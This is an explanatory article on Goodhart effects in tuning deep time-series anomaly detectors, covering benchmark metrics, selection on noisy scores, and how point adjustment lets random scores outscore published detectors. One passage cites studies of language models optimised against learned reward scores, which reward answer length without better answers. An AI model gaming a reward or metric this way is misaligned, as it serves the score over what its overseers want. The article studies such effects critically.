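# Goodhart effects in deep anomaly detection: what happens when detectors are tuned to a single metric

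## How are deep anomaly detectors scored and tuned?

Deep anomaly detectors use neural networks to find the parts of a dataset that depart from normal behaviour, such as a tampered valve in a water plant or a failing server in a data centre. Researchers usually choose, tune and publish a detector based on a single score from a public benchmark, and that score can rise while detection stays the same or gets worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Much of the evidence comes from time series, which are readings ordered by time. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* analyses 37 metrics for such data and attributes the field's uncertainty about which methods perform best largely to flawed evaluation.

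### From sensor readings to alarms

The raw material is a table of readings from one or more sensors at successive time points. Kim, Choi and colleagues, in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022), set the task out formally. Software cuts the series into overlapping windows of τ consecutive time points, each starting one step after the last. A network takes in a window w and produces an output ŵ of the same shape. The anomaly score, for which higher means more abnormal, is then typically the mean squared difference between the two:

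A(w) = (1/τ) × ‖w − ŵ‖²

In a reconstruction detector, ŵ is the network's reconstruction of its input. The network is usually an autoencoder, which compresses the window into a small set of internal numbers and expands it again. Wagner, Michels and colleagues (2023) explain in *TimeSeAD* that the narrow middle prevents the network from simply copying its input, so it has to rely on regularities in its training data. Because those data are normal, or nearly so, the network should reconstruct an abnormal window badly. A forecasting detector works on the same principle, but it predicts the next reading or readings from the preceding ones, and its score is the gap between the predicted and actual values. Both designs assume that a network with a low error on normal data will have a high error on anomalies, but nothing in training enforces this. The network may have a low error on an anomaly,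 or a high error on behaviour that is normal but rare.

With several sensors the network leaves one error per sensor at each time point, and some rule has to turn these into a single score. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe two common ways to put the sensors on one scale, by median and interquartile range or by mean and standard deviation, after which they take the largest absolute error. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*, treat this step as a module of its own, the scoring function, and crossed ten models with four versions of it:

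- The plain version subtracts each sensor's average training error and takes the root mean square across sensors.
- The static Gaussian version fits a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ to each sensor's training errors. It gives an error e the score −log(1 − Φ((e − μ)/σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and adds up the sensors.
- The dynamic Gaussian version recalculates μ and σ over a trailing stretch of the series, so that slow drift does not look abnormal.
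- The smoothed version also blurs the dynamic scores over time, so that sensors reacting to one event at slightly different moments reinforce each other.

On a water-treatment benchmark, the composite F-score of one simple autoencoder ranged from about 0.1 to 0.6 depending on the scoring function. This F-score combines precision over time points with recall over whole events. When the models all used the same smoothed scoring function, all but one scored between about 0.4 and 0.6. A gain that a paper credits to its network may therefore come from the scoring function applied afterwards.

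The last step is to set a threshold δ. The detector flags every time point whose score exceeds δ, and the operator receives these flags as alarms.

### The basic metrics

To mark a detector, evaluators compare its flags with labels that people have attached to the test data. An anomaly segment is an unbroken run of time points labelled anomalous, standing for one real event. Prevalence is the share of test points with that label. Suppose a test set has 10,000 time points, 500 of them anomalous, so that prevalence is 5%, and a detector flags 600 points:

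| | Labelled anomalous | Labelled normal |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 true positives (TP) | 300 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | 200 false negatives (FN) | 9,200 true negatives (TN) |

Three numbers follow from the table:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 300/600 = 0.50
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 300/500 = 0.60
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.55

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. Point-wise F1 counts every time point separately and ignores which points belong to the same event. For example, 300 correctly flagged points might cover part of every anomalous segment, or all of the longest one and none of the rest. Many papers have therefore used point adjustment, which counts a whole segment as detected if the detector flags any point in it.

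An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing what a trivial detector would get. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the anomaly prevalence π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). Random scores can do no better on average. When Kim and colleagues scored random noise without point adjustment, they got 0.109 on a benchmark with 5.77% prevalence and 0.190 on one with 10.5%, matching the formula. On a popular benchmark with 27.8% prevalence, this baseline is about 0.43, so an F1 of 0.45 would be barely above it, though the same score would be far above the baseline on the first benchmark.

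F1 also depends on the threshold. Two other metrics avoid this by covering all thresholds at once. ROC-AUC is the area under the curve of the true positive rate (another name for recall) against the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN). It has a handy reading as a probability, which Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, use as their definition. Draw one anomalous and one normal example at random, with scores s⁺ and s⁻:

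ROC-AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

A detector with no skill gets 0.5. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. As the threshold falls and recall climbs through the values R₁, R₂ and so on, with precisions P₁, P₂ and so on, a standard way to compute it is

PR-AUC = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

and its no-skill value is roughly the prevalence.

ROC-AUC and PR-AUC can disagree sharply when anomalies are rare. In the example above, the false positive rate is 300/9,500, or about 3%. If only 50 of the 10,000 points were anomalous and the true and false positive rates stayed the same, the detector would make 30 correct flags and about 314 false ones. Precision would drop from 50% to 9%, but the detector's position on the ROC curve would not change. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), the paper behind the large TSB-AD benchmark, Liu and Paparrizos show a case where a detector has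 a ROC-AUC of 0.97 but still misses two anomalies. They consider PR-AUC more informative for such data.

### Why choices drift towards the test set

Anomalies are rare and labels are expensive, so training data usually have none. Kim and colleagues, for example, assume labels only for the test set. A network can still be trained without labels by reducing its reconstruction or forecasting error. Choosing between trained networks is harder, because the error on normal data measures how well a network models normality, not how well it separates anomalies from normal data.

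One label-free option is to hold back some normal data and keep the network with the lowest error on it, as Garg and colleagues did for three of their models. Such rules may not help much. Lu and Yan cite an earlier evaluation in which stand-alone label-free criteria did not significantly outperform picking a model at random. In practice, a researcher choosing among ten versions of a detector has only one informative source, the test data reserved for final evaluation.

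Researchers can use test labels openly. Garg and colleagues use the best-F1 threshold, the one that gives the highest F1 on the test labels, to show an upper limit on performance, and they say it is "not applicable in practice". But test labels are also used in ways that papers do not mention. Lu and Yan audited detectors of anomalous graphs, such as molecules, in a related field that also lacks labels. Besides the main benchmark, they examined 14 code bases and found that eight used test labels to choose hyperparameters or decide when to stop training.

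A labelled tuning set, separate from the test set, makes it possible to tune a detector without using the test labels. TSB-AD provides 48 single-sensor and 20 multi-sensor series for tuning, and 350 and 180 respectively for evaluation. *Surprised by Attention* (2026) chooses its hyperparameters on the 20 multi-sensor tuning series and applies them unchanged to a private stream of vehicle data. It doesn't use that stream's labels for thresholds or early stopping either. A separate tuning set requires extra labels, and most older benchmarks don't include one.

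### Where a metric can steer the result

Between an idea and a published score lie seven choices, in roughly this order:

1. Network design. Researchers try layers, attention mechanisms and loss functions, and keep what scores well. *LEAP* (2026) reports a careful version of this. Its design comparisons use only the tuning series, with a statistical test on the differences series by series, and they reject settings that raise the average while badly hurting a substantial minority of series.

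2. Hyperparameters, such as window length, learning rate or the number of layers. Liu and Paparrizos tried more than 450 variants of 40 algorithms and kept the top scorer on the tuning series for each. According to Wagner and colleagues, some papers seem to tune on the test set itself. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) applies a single configuration to every series, which rules out tuning series by series. It does not by itself rule out picking that configuration for its score: the window length, width and depth all sit at the top of the paper's own sweeps.

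3. Training epoch. A network changes with each pass through the data, and someone has to decide which state to keep. For 12 graph detectors on nine datasets, Lu and Yan found that keeping the state with the best test score, instead of the final one, added 5.12 points of ROC-AUC on a scale of 100. They link about half of that gain to choosing and reporting on the same graphs. The size of the effect may differ in time series.

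4. Score normalisation and smoothing. Garg and colleagues say frankly that they set the width of their smoothing filter by a loose search for good test performance, arriving at 120 for two water datasets and 1 for a server dataset. Because of this they preferred the unsmoothed scores when comparing networks.

5. Threshold. Besides the best-F1 threshold there are milder uses of the labels, for example a threshold that flags exactly as many points as are truly anomalous.

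6. Random seed. Networks start from random weights, so two runs of the same code give different scores. Mejri, Lopez-Fuentes and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection in time-series*, run each experiment five times and report the mean and standard deviation. Printing only the highest of N runs, or best-of-N reporting, passes luck off as quality.

7. Publication. Kim and colleagues describe a literature in which each new method reports a higher F1 than its predecessors. A method with a lower score is presumably harder to publish, and if so, the published record is itself a selection by metric.

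Only the threshold search routinely optimises the metric directly. It sweeps all possible values of δ and keeps the one with the highest F1; Sarfraz and colleagues include this maximum over thresholds in their definition of the score. Hyperparameter and smoothing searches come close to direct optimisation when the grid is fine or an automatic optimiser runs them. Choices of design, epoch, seed and what to publish use the metric only to select among candidates that arise for other reasons, such as a researcher's hunch, the training loss or chance. Training usually doesn't use the metric, since it adjusts the network's weights to reduce reconstruction or forecasting error.

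Selection cannot raise a score above that of the best candidate in the pool, but the pool grows quickly. Five designs, 15 hyperparameter settings, 30 epochs and five seeds make 11,250 candidates before anyone chooses a threshold. Switching from F1 to ROC-AUC or PR-AUC removes the choice of threshold but leaves the researcher with the other six choices.

### The benchmarks

Eight datasets recur in this literature. Several are old, but *FirstDiff* (2026) still describes SWaT, PSM, SMD, MSL and SMAP as widely used.

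| Benchmark | Domain | Sensors | Prevalence | Segment length in time points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) | Small-scale water treatment plant under staged attacks | 51 | 12.1% | about 600 on average, one above 35,000 |
| WADI (Water Distribution) | Small-scale water distribution network under staged attacks | 123 | 5.8% | 90 to 1,740 |
| SMD (Server Machine Dataset) | 28 servers of an internet company | 38 | 4.2% | 90 on average |
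| MSL (Mars Science Laboratory) | Telemetry from a Mars rover | 55 | 10.5% | 11 to 1,141 |
| SMAP (Soil Moisture Active Passive) | Telemetry from a satellite | 25 | 12.8% | 31 to 4,218, about 1,000 on average |
| NAB (Numenta Anomaly Benchmark) | Mixed streaming data | 1 | 10.6% | 370 on average |
| PSM (Pooled Server Metrics) | Application servers at eBay | 25 | 27.8% | unknown |
| UCR anomaly archive | Medicine, sports, robotics and other fields | 1 | 0.4% | 199 on average |

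The figures for the two water datasets, SMD and the two spacecraft datasets come from Kim and colleagues, Wagner and colleagues and Garg and colleagues, whose event durations convert directly into time points. *SimAD* (2024) gives the numbers for PSM, and Mejri and colleagues give the prevalence for UCR. The NAB figures and the UCR segment length come from *Patch-based Memory Gate Model in Time Series Foundation Model* (2025) and describe the curated versions in TSB-AD, where UCR has a slightly higher prevalence of 0.6%. "Sensors" is a loose label for MSL and SMAP, where each series has one real sensor and the other columns encode commands sent to the spacecraft.

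Even these basic statistics depend on how the dataset is prepared. Garg and colleagues list SWaT with a prevalence of 4.65%, well under half the usual figure, in a test set about 35,000 points shorter. Both differences are consistent with the removal of a single attack, the very long one in the table. That attack accounts for roughly two thirds of all anomalous points in the full test set, so a detector that flagged all of it and nothing else would have a point-wise F1 of about 0.79.

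## How can tuning raise a score without improving detection?

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers put pressure on it to control something. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. Neither wording helps estimate how far a detector chosen for its F1 is likely to fall short of expectations, but a small model does.

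### The winner of forty

A metric can be written as M = G + e. G is the real quality of detection, or what the operator wants from the alarms, such as catching every attack on a water plant early with few false alarms. The discrepancy e is everything else that affects the score, including a lucky random seed, quirks of the test set, and flaws in the scoring rule. Nobody can measure G directly. None of the 37 metrics in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* meets all of the paper's formal criteria for a good metric, which cover detection, redundant alarms and timing.

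Suppose a researcher tries forty versions of a detector and keeps the one with the highest M. Across the versions, G and e vary independently and follow normal distributions, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04 on the F1 scale. Variances add, so M has a variance of 0.0004 + 0.0016 = 0.0020 and a standard deviation of about 0.045. The highest of forty independent normal draws lies on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winner's M about 0.097 above the average version. If m is a version's lead in M over that average, its expected lead in G is

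E[G | M = m] = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)) × m

The fraction is 0.0004/0.0020, or one fifth, which is the share of the variance in M that comes from differences in G. The winner's G is therefore only about 0.019 above average, and a paper that reported the lead in M as the improvement would overstate it fivefold.

Choosing by M still helps here. On average, the winner is better than the average version, but by less than half of the 0.043 that a researcher able to see G could have gained, and it has roughly a one in seven chance of being worse. A bigger pool widens the gap between the winner's lead in M and its lead in G. With 11,250 independent candidates, the expected lead would be about 0.17 in M and 0.035 in G. Real versions of one detector resemble each other, so a pool of that size behaves like a smaller pool of independent candidates.

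### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which selection or control can separate a metric from its goal. The forty detectors illustrate the regressional variant, in which anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. In anomaly detection, the most obvious source of noise is the random seed. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), this variant seems the easiest to overcome, because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. In the example, the researcher would divide the winner's lead by five. But finding the right divisor requires repeated runs to measure how much of the spread is noise. The correction also can change the choice of winner only if some candidates have noisier scores than others.

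In the extremal variant, selection pushes into a region where the usual relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its readings no longer track the damage as they did. Similarly, a detection metric might track quality well among detectors that raise a few compact alarms but fail for detectors that scatter flags over the whole series. Point adjustment is the obvious candidate for this kind of failure, because it can give even random scores a high F1. *Embedded Agency* likens regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation, and says extremal effects are harder to anticipate because the change is sharp. Dividing by a fixed factor such as five wouldn't correct for them, because a ratio estimated on ordinary candidates may not apply to extreme ones.

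Causal effects arise when someone intervenes on a thing that goes along with quality but does not produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models tuned against a learned score, uses answer length as its example. Informative answers may tend to be long, so the learned score may come to reward length, and selecting on it then yields longer answers that are no better. Smoothing an anomaly score can work in the same way. A detector that recognises an anomaly from start to finish has high scores throughout the segment, so smooth scores and good detection go together, but a filter can smooth a poor detector's scores too. (Smoothing can also bring a real gain.)

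Choosing the threshold that gives the best F1 is a purer case because it raises M without changing the ranking of time points. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains* (2025) combines this threshold with a grid of smoothing factors. It reports the result as a "peak F1-score", which it presents as what the detector would achieve given an adequate threshold. Reporting this score is harmless if readers treat it as an upper limit.

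The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law involves other people with their own aims. The usual example is a supposed episode in colonial India, where the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. In benchmarking, readers and reviewers reward a high F1, and researchers want to publish. This pressure could affect which version of a dataset they use. Sarfraz and colleagues point out that several papers use only some of the sensors in WADI, the water distribution benchmark, without explaining why or saying which ones. In their comparison, a graph-based detector, GDN, had a point-wise F1 of 0.347 with all 127 sensors and 0.571 on a version with 112. The two versions also differ in the prevalence of anomalies, at 9.5% and 5.3%, so the scores are not comparable. A reader who compared them anyway would see a large improvement even though the detector was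 the same. None of this shows that anyone picked the smaller version for its scores.

A researcher tuning alone and in good faith will run into regressional, extremal and causal effects. Adversarial effects require other people with their own goals, but those people need not be dishonest. In one version that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, an incentive leads people to adopt the metric as a goal, and their own selection then produces regressional or extremal effects.

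*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful and that its regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, because the relationship between M and G does not collapse in the example of the forty detectors. An extra point of M corresponds to a fifth of a point of G even at the highest scores. But the gain in a results table is inflated whether or not the relationship collapses, so a broad definition is more useful here. A Goodhart effect is a gain on a chosen measure, caused by selecting on that measure, that is not matched by a gain in what it was meant to measure.

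### When harder tuning does harm

When G and e are independent and normally distributed, selecting harder on M always improves G a little. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also uses M = G + e with an independent e, and proves that the effect on G depends on the tail of e, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. When G lies between 0 and 1, as a detection score does, and e has an exponential tail, G rises at first and then stays flat while M keeps growing. When e follows a power law, which makes extreme values much more common, G rises, peaks and then falls back to the average of an unselected candidate. Since G cannot exceed 1, a very high M almost has to come from a very large discrepancy.

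F1 has a ceiling too, so its discrepancy cannot have an infinite tail. But a single outlier can have the same effect. Suppose a bug in one of the forty versions leaks labels into the evaluation and adds 0.4 to its score. That version will almost certainly score highest. The lead in M grows from 0.097 to about 0.4, while the expected lead in G drops from 0.019 to zero.

A metric can correlate well with the goal across all candidates and still give its best score to one that does badly on the goal. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, an essay on the limits of AI, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) call a benchmark valid only as long as scores on it correlate with the ability it was designed to detect, but meeting that condition doesn't rule out this problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system with a measure that underestimated how far users' tastes shift towards what they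 are shown. Over 100,000 settings, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, yet the setting that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, against 56,539 for the best setting available. As a rough rule, they advise against keeping less than the top 14% when the correlation is 0.99 and the discrepancy between measure and goal is heavy-tailed. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, their approximation allows selection as strict as one in tens of billions at the same correlation.

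All of these proofs but one assume that e has nothing to do with G. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and define four outcomes as selection on M becomes ever stricter:

| Outcome | Correlation of M and G among the top candidates | Expected G |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Approaches its maximum |
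| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The labels are stricter than in the 2024 paper, where "strong" meant only that M and G become negatively correlated among the top candidates.

If G and e are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, then for high thresholds m

E[G | M > m] ≈ (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

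With c = 0 and the variances from the example, the factor is again one fifth. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the outcome is benign as long as G varies more than e. The top candidates are better than the rest, but M becomes less and less useful for identifying the best of them. On a leaderboard, the leading group would be strong, but the order within it would be nearly arbitrary.

The forty detectors do not meet that condition, because e varies twice as much as G. If the two are independent, this only makes selection inefficient. If their correlation is below −0.5, a + c is negative and selection tends to lower G. At −0.75, for example, the winner would be about 0.061 above average in M and 0.015 *below* average in G. Such a correlation could arise if a scoring rule rewarded a trait that makes detection worse. Sarfraz and colleagues suspect that point adjustment does this, and write that under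 it models "implicitly optimize for near random predictions".

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case with a strong effect. Here G follows an exponential distribution, e has a heavy tail, and very large discrepancies occur mostly in candidates with a low G. Expected G then shrinks roughly as (η/m)^(b−1), where m is the threshold, η sets the scale of the discrepancy, and b now stands for the shape of its tail, with a higher b meaning a lighter tail. Doubling m cuts expected G to a quarter if b is 3, and to a sixteenth if b is 5. A lighter tail therefore makes expected G fall faster, the reverse of what happens when e is independent. This is a single, carefully chosen form of dependence, and it is not known how often anything like it occurs in detection benchmarks. Majka and El-Mhamdi propose measuring the tails of real metrics as future work.

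### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics of anomaly detection benchmarks tend to conflate three claims: that a metric gives high scores to detectors with no skill, that tuning on it selects worse detectors, and that the field's reported progress was illusory.

One way to show that a metric rewards detectors with no skill is to score output that contains no information about the anomalies and compare it with trained detectors on the same data. Kim and colleagues did this with random scores. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) tests a range of metrics this way and reports that they differ by up to an order of magnitude in how well they separate genuine detectors from random guessing. Lyu (2026) shows in *Did We Actually Fix It?* that a metric can pass the test against one random run and still fail against the best of many.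 Failure counts heavily against a metric, but it does not prove that anyone has made a poor choice of detector, because the metric may still rank real detectors sensibly if none of them resembles noise.

Finding out whether tuning selects worse detectors takes an experiment. The researcher picks one winner from a pool of candidates by the suspect metric and another from the same pool by an alternative, then compares the two on held-out series, using a measure that neither choice relied on. Agreement between metrics is not a good substitute, because selection keeps only the top candidate. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2022), which aims to find the models with the highest adjusted F1, reports that this score correlates positively with VUS-ROC, a variant of ROC-AUC that tolerates small errors in timing. Lyu compared the rankings of six detectors under different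 metrics and found a mean rank correlation of 0.68, yet on most series the metrics ranked different detectors first. Six detectors make for a coarse test, and disagreement alone does not show which metric led to the worse choice.

Testing the historical claim about progress means rescoring detectors from successive years under one protocol, with equal tuning effort and simple baselines, and checking whether the later ones are better. If they are not, that would not by itself show that the metric is to blame, because a mislabelled dataset or a missing baseline can make a field appear to advance without any Goodhart effect. Liu and Paparrizos list flawed datasets and inconsistent benchmarking as problems alongside biased measures, and Sarfraz and colleagues attribute what they call an "illusion of progress" partly to weak comparisons with simpler methods. Some of an inflated gain can also be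 real, as a fifth of the winner's lead was in the forty-detector example.

The signature of a Goodhart effect is a gain on the tuned metric with no gain, or a loss, on a sound measure that nobody tuned. *Better Call Reward* (2026), on language models trained for legal reasoning, expresses this as a gap that grows over training:

gap = (Mₜ − M₀) − α × (Gₜ − G₀)

Here t is the training step and α is a constant that puts the two gains on one scale. For a detector, t could count rounds of tuning, and the untuned measure would have to stand in for G. The paper fits α on the first tenth of training and assumes that the metric and the goal move together then. If a metric is misleading from the start, this assumption fails and the gap is unreliable.

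Sarfraz and colleagues compared two detectors on SWaT, the water treatment benchmark, and their ranking depended on the metric. One was Anomaly Transformer, an attention-based network, and the other was principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that reconstructs the readings from a few combinations of sensors. The network had a higher F1 than PCA after point adjustment (0.941 against 0.895), but a lower point-wise F1 (0.765 against 0.833) and a much lower F1 computed over whole ranges (0.331 against 0.574). Selecting on the adjusted score could produce this pattern, but the comparison cannot show that it did, because the two finished detectors differ in many ways.

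A small real gain is also easy to miss. In the example, the winner's true lead is 0.019, while the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 0.04. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 16 independent scores, so a detector that shows no gain on one or two benchmarks may well have improved modestly. The choice of untuned measure matters just as much. If it shares the tuned metric's flaws, the false gain will appear on both and look real. If it serves a different purpose, such as early warning instead of full coverage of each event, a loss may only reflect a trade-off the operator would gladly accept.

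## Why does point adjustment give random scores a high F1?

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018) introduced point adjustment in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications* to score detectors by incident instead of by time point. They used it to evaluate Donut, an autoencoder-based detector for business figures such as page views and orders at a large internet company. They reasoned that the people who watch such figures don't care how many individual minutes a detector flags, because one alert during an incident is enough to make them look. They therefore treated every point in an anomaly segment as flagged if the detector had flagged at least one of them, and left points outside the segments unchanged.

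They illustrate the rule with ten time points, of which points 3 to 5 and 8 to 10 are anomalous. The detector flags points 1, 4, 5 and 6. Only points 4 and 5 are correct, so precision is 2/4, recall is 2/6, and the point-wise F1 is 0.40. Point adjustment adds a flag at point 3 because the detector flagged other points in the same anomalous segment. Precision becomes 3/5, recall becomes 3/6, and F1 rises to 0.55. The rule cannot lower F1, since it turns missed points into hits and leaves the number of false alarms unchanged.

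Xu and colleagues wrote that a single alert is good enough "if the delay is not too long". They didn't build this condition into the rule, but they reported the average delay alongside F1.

### From short anomalies to long ones

The three datasets that Xu and colleagues used had one reading a minute, and only 0.41% to 1.54% of points were anomalous. The anomalies were also very short compared with those in some later datasets, as Sørbø and Ruocco (2023) point out in *Navigating the Metric Maze*, a survey of twenty metrics. Point adjustment is fairly safe under these conditions. For example, if anomalous segments were ten points long and 0.41% of points were anomalous, random noise could not reach a PA-F1 above about 0.06, by the formula derived below, whereas Donut's best scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.9.

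Other researchers then applied the rule to different data. In 2019 the paper on OmniAnomaly, another autoencoder-based detector, used it on SMD, a server benchmark released with the detector. Papers on the detectors USAD and THOC used it in 2020. *An Unsupervised Short- and Long-Term Mask Representation* (2022) applied it to SWaT, SMAP and MSL, citing earlier papers for the practice, and *Beyond Sharing* (2023) applied it to SMD, SWaT and WADI. Sørbø and Ruocco cite 16 works that use it. According to Kim and colleagues, some papers reported only the adjusted score, so readers could not see how much of it came from the adjustment.

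Many segments in these benchmarks are far longer. A detector that flags one second of the longest SWaT attack gets credit for detecting all of its nearly ten hours.

### The arithmetic of a random score

Suppose a detector gives each time point an independent random score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and flags every score above a threshold δ. It flags any given point with probability 1 − δ, whether or not the point is anomalous. It misses a segment of L points only if all L scores fall below δ, which has probability δ^L. After point adjustment the segment counts either completely or not at all, so the expected recall is

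recall = 1 − δ^L

If π is the prevalence, credited points make up an expected share π × recall of the whole series. The false alarms make up a share (1 − π)(1 − δ), which point adjustment doesn't change. Precision is therefore

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π)(1 − δ))

These are ratios of average counts. In a single run with a single segment, recall is either 0 or 1. (The equations printed by Kim and colleagues also divide δ^L by the prevalence. This is a slip, since it would make recall negative at high thresholds, but it doesn't affect their conclusion.)

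Take a prevalence of 5%, a segment of 1,000 points and a threshold of 0.995:

| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without point adjustment | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.009 |
| With point adjustment | 0.993 | 0.913 | 0.951 |

At 5% prevalence, a segment of 1,000 anomalous points comes with 19,000 normal ones. The detector flags about 5 of the anomalous points and 95 of the normal ones. Point adjustment then counts all 1,000 anomalous points as detected, but leaves the 95 false alarms unchanged.

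Longer segments make this worse. With a segment of 5,000 points and the same prevalence, a detector can raise its threshold until it again expects 5 hits and 95 false alarms, but now the hits earn 5,000 points of credit. The best PA-F1 that random scores can reach at 5% prevalence, using the formula and the most favourable threshold, rises quickly with length:

| Segment length | Best PA-F1 for random scores |
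|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 |

Higher prevalence also helps random scores, because there are fewer normal points to flag by mistake for each anomalous one.

*TimeSeriesBench* (2024), a benchmark for industrial use, equivalently describes point adjustment as giving every point in an anomaly segment the highest score in that segment. The highest of 1,000 random scores averages 0.999, while a normal point's single score averages 0.5. Point adjustment therefore amounts to best-of-N reporting within the metric, with N equal to the segment's length. Because it applies only to segments labeled as anomalies, it adds information about the labels to scores that had none.

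The usual best-F1 threshold gives random scores a further advantage. When a series has only one anomaly segment, the search can place the threshold just below the highest score in that segment. On average, about (1 − π)/π normal points score above that threshold, regardless of the segment's length. At 5% prevalence, a 1,000-point segment gives about 19 false alarms against 1,000 credited points, for a PA-F1 of about 0.99. With many segments, these chance gains tend to average out.

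### Random scores against published detectors

In a paper first posted in September 2021, Kim and colleagues tested uniform random scores on five benchmarks. They used the best threshold and averaged the results over five seeds. They compared these results with those of seven published detectors, taking the best scores from the original papers or official reproductions where available, and otherwise running the published code.

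| Benchmark | PA-F1, random scores | PA-F1, best of seven detectors | Point-wise F1, random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.969 | 0.935 (GDN) | 0.216 |
| WADI | 0.965 | 0.855 (GDN) | 0.109 |
| MSL | 0.931 | 0.927 (USAD) | 0.190 |
| SMAP | 0.961 | 0.942 (MSCRED) | 0.227 |
| SMD | 0.804 | 0.944 (OmniAnomaly) | 0.080 |

Random scores came first on four of the five benchmarks. The lead on MSL is too small to mean much, but even a tie with random noise would be a problem. The point-wise and adjusted F1 scores come from very different thresholds. The point-wise F1 is close to that of a baseline that flags everything, while the adjusted F1 is highest when the detector flags very little.

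SMD is the exception because its anomalies are short and fairly rare. For an average segment length of 90 points and a prevalence of 4.2%, the formula gives a best PA-F1 of about 0.73. This occurs at a threshold near 0.98, where recall is about 0.85 and precision 0.64. Detecting short segments with random scores requires a lower threshold, which adds false alarms, and each detected segment adds fewer true positives.

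The measured score of 0.804 is higher than 0.73 partly because segment lengths vary too widely for the average to be representative. Alves, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection*, count 327 segments in SMD, ranging from 2 to 3,161 points, with a standard deviation of 238. An anomalous point picked at random therefore lies, on average, in a segment of about 720 points. PA-F1 counts points, so the few long segments dominate the score, and random scores hit long segments most easily. For example, nine segments of 20 points and one of 720 also average 90, but they raise the best PA-F1 for random scores to about 0.83. Choosing thresholds machine by machine may also have raised the measured score, since some of the 28 machines have only a handful of segments and one has a single segment.

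Even on SMD, four of the seven trained detectors had a lower PA-F1 than random scores.

Garg and colleagues ran a similar test on seven datasets at about the same time, comparing random scores with the best detector in their study, which trains a separate small autoencoder for each sensor. Random scores had a higher PA-F1 on three datasets: SWaT (0.917 against 0.869), WADI (0.961 against 0.957) and SKAB, which comes from a water circulation system (0.986 against 0.970). The formula predicts much of this pattern. For SKAB, where prevalence is 37% and the 34 events average about 380 points, it gives 0.986, the same as the measured score. For data from a sugar factory, where prevalence is 1.5% and events average about 190 points, it gives 0.68, and the measured score was 0.637.

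The formula fits the two spacecraft datasets less well. Garg and colleagues measured 0.851 for random scores on MSL and 0.742 on SMAP, while the formula and the experiment by Kim and colleagues both give values above 0.9. Garg and colleagues score each spacecraft series separately and average the results, whereas Kim and colleagues seem to have scored each dataset as a whole. This may explain part of the difference, since a series whose only anomaly is short counts as much in an average as one with a very long anomaly. The size of the advantage therefore depends on details that papers often leave out, but random scores had a PA-F1 above 0.6 in all seven datasets.

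On WADI, random scores reached an F1 of 0.961 while flagging only 0.17% of time points, or about 290 out of 172,801. Only about 17 of those would normally fall inside the 14 attacks. At that rate, a typical attack of 700 points has a 30% chance of going unflagged, so this run was probably lucky, and the best-F1 search picked the threshold that happened to give the highest F1.

Lyu confirmed the effect more recently, using PA-F1 to check software for testing newer metrics. Random scores reached a PA-F1 of 0.891 on artificial labels. On the UCR archive, a single attempt by a no-skill detector generally reached at least 90% of the best real detector's PA-F1 on at least a quarter of the series. That is surprisingly high given a median prevalence of only 0.34%. However, each UCR series has just one anomaly, and a best-F1 threshold helps noise most in that case.

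### Why scattered spikes beat accurate detection

Point adjustment favours scores with rare, isolated spikes spread over the whole series. One flagged point inside an anomalous segment marks the whole segment as detected, so a second adds nothing. Outside these segments, every flagged point is a false positive. A detector with no information about where the anomalies are therefore does best by flagging points just often enough to hit most of the long segments once.

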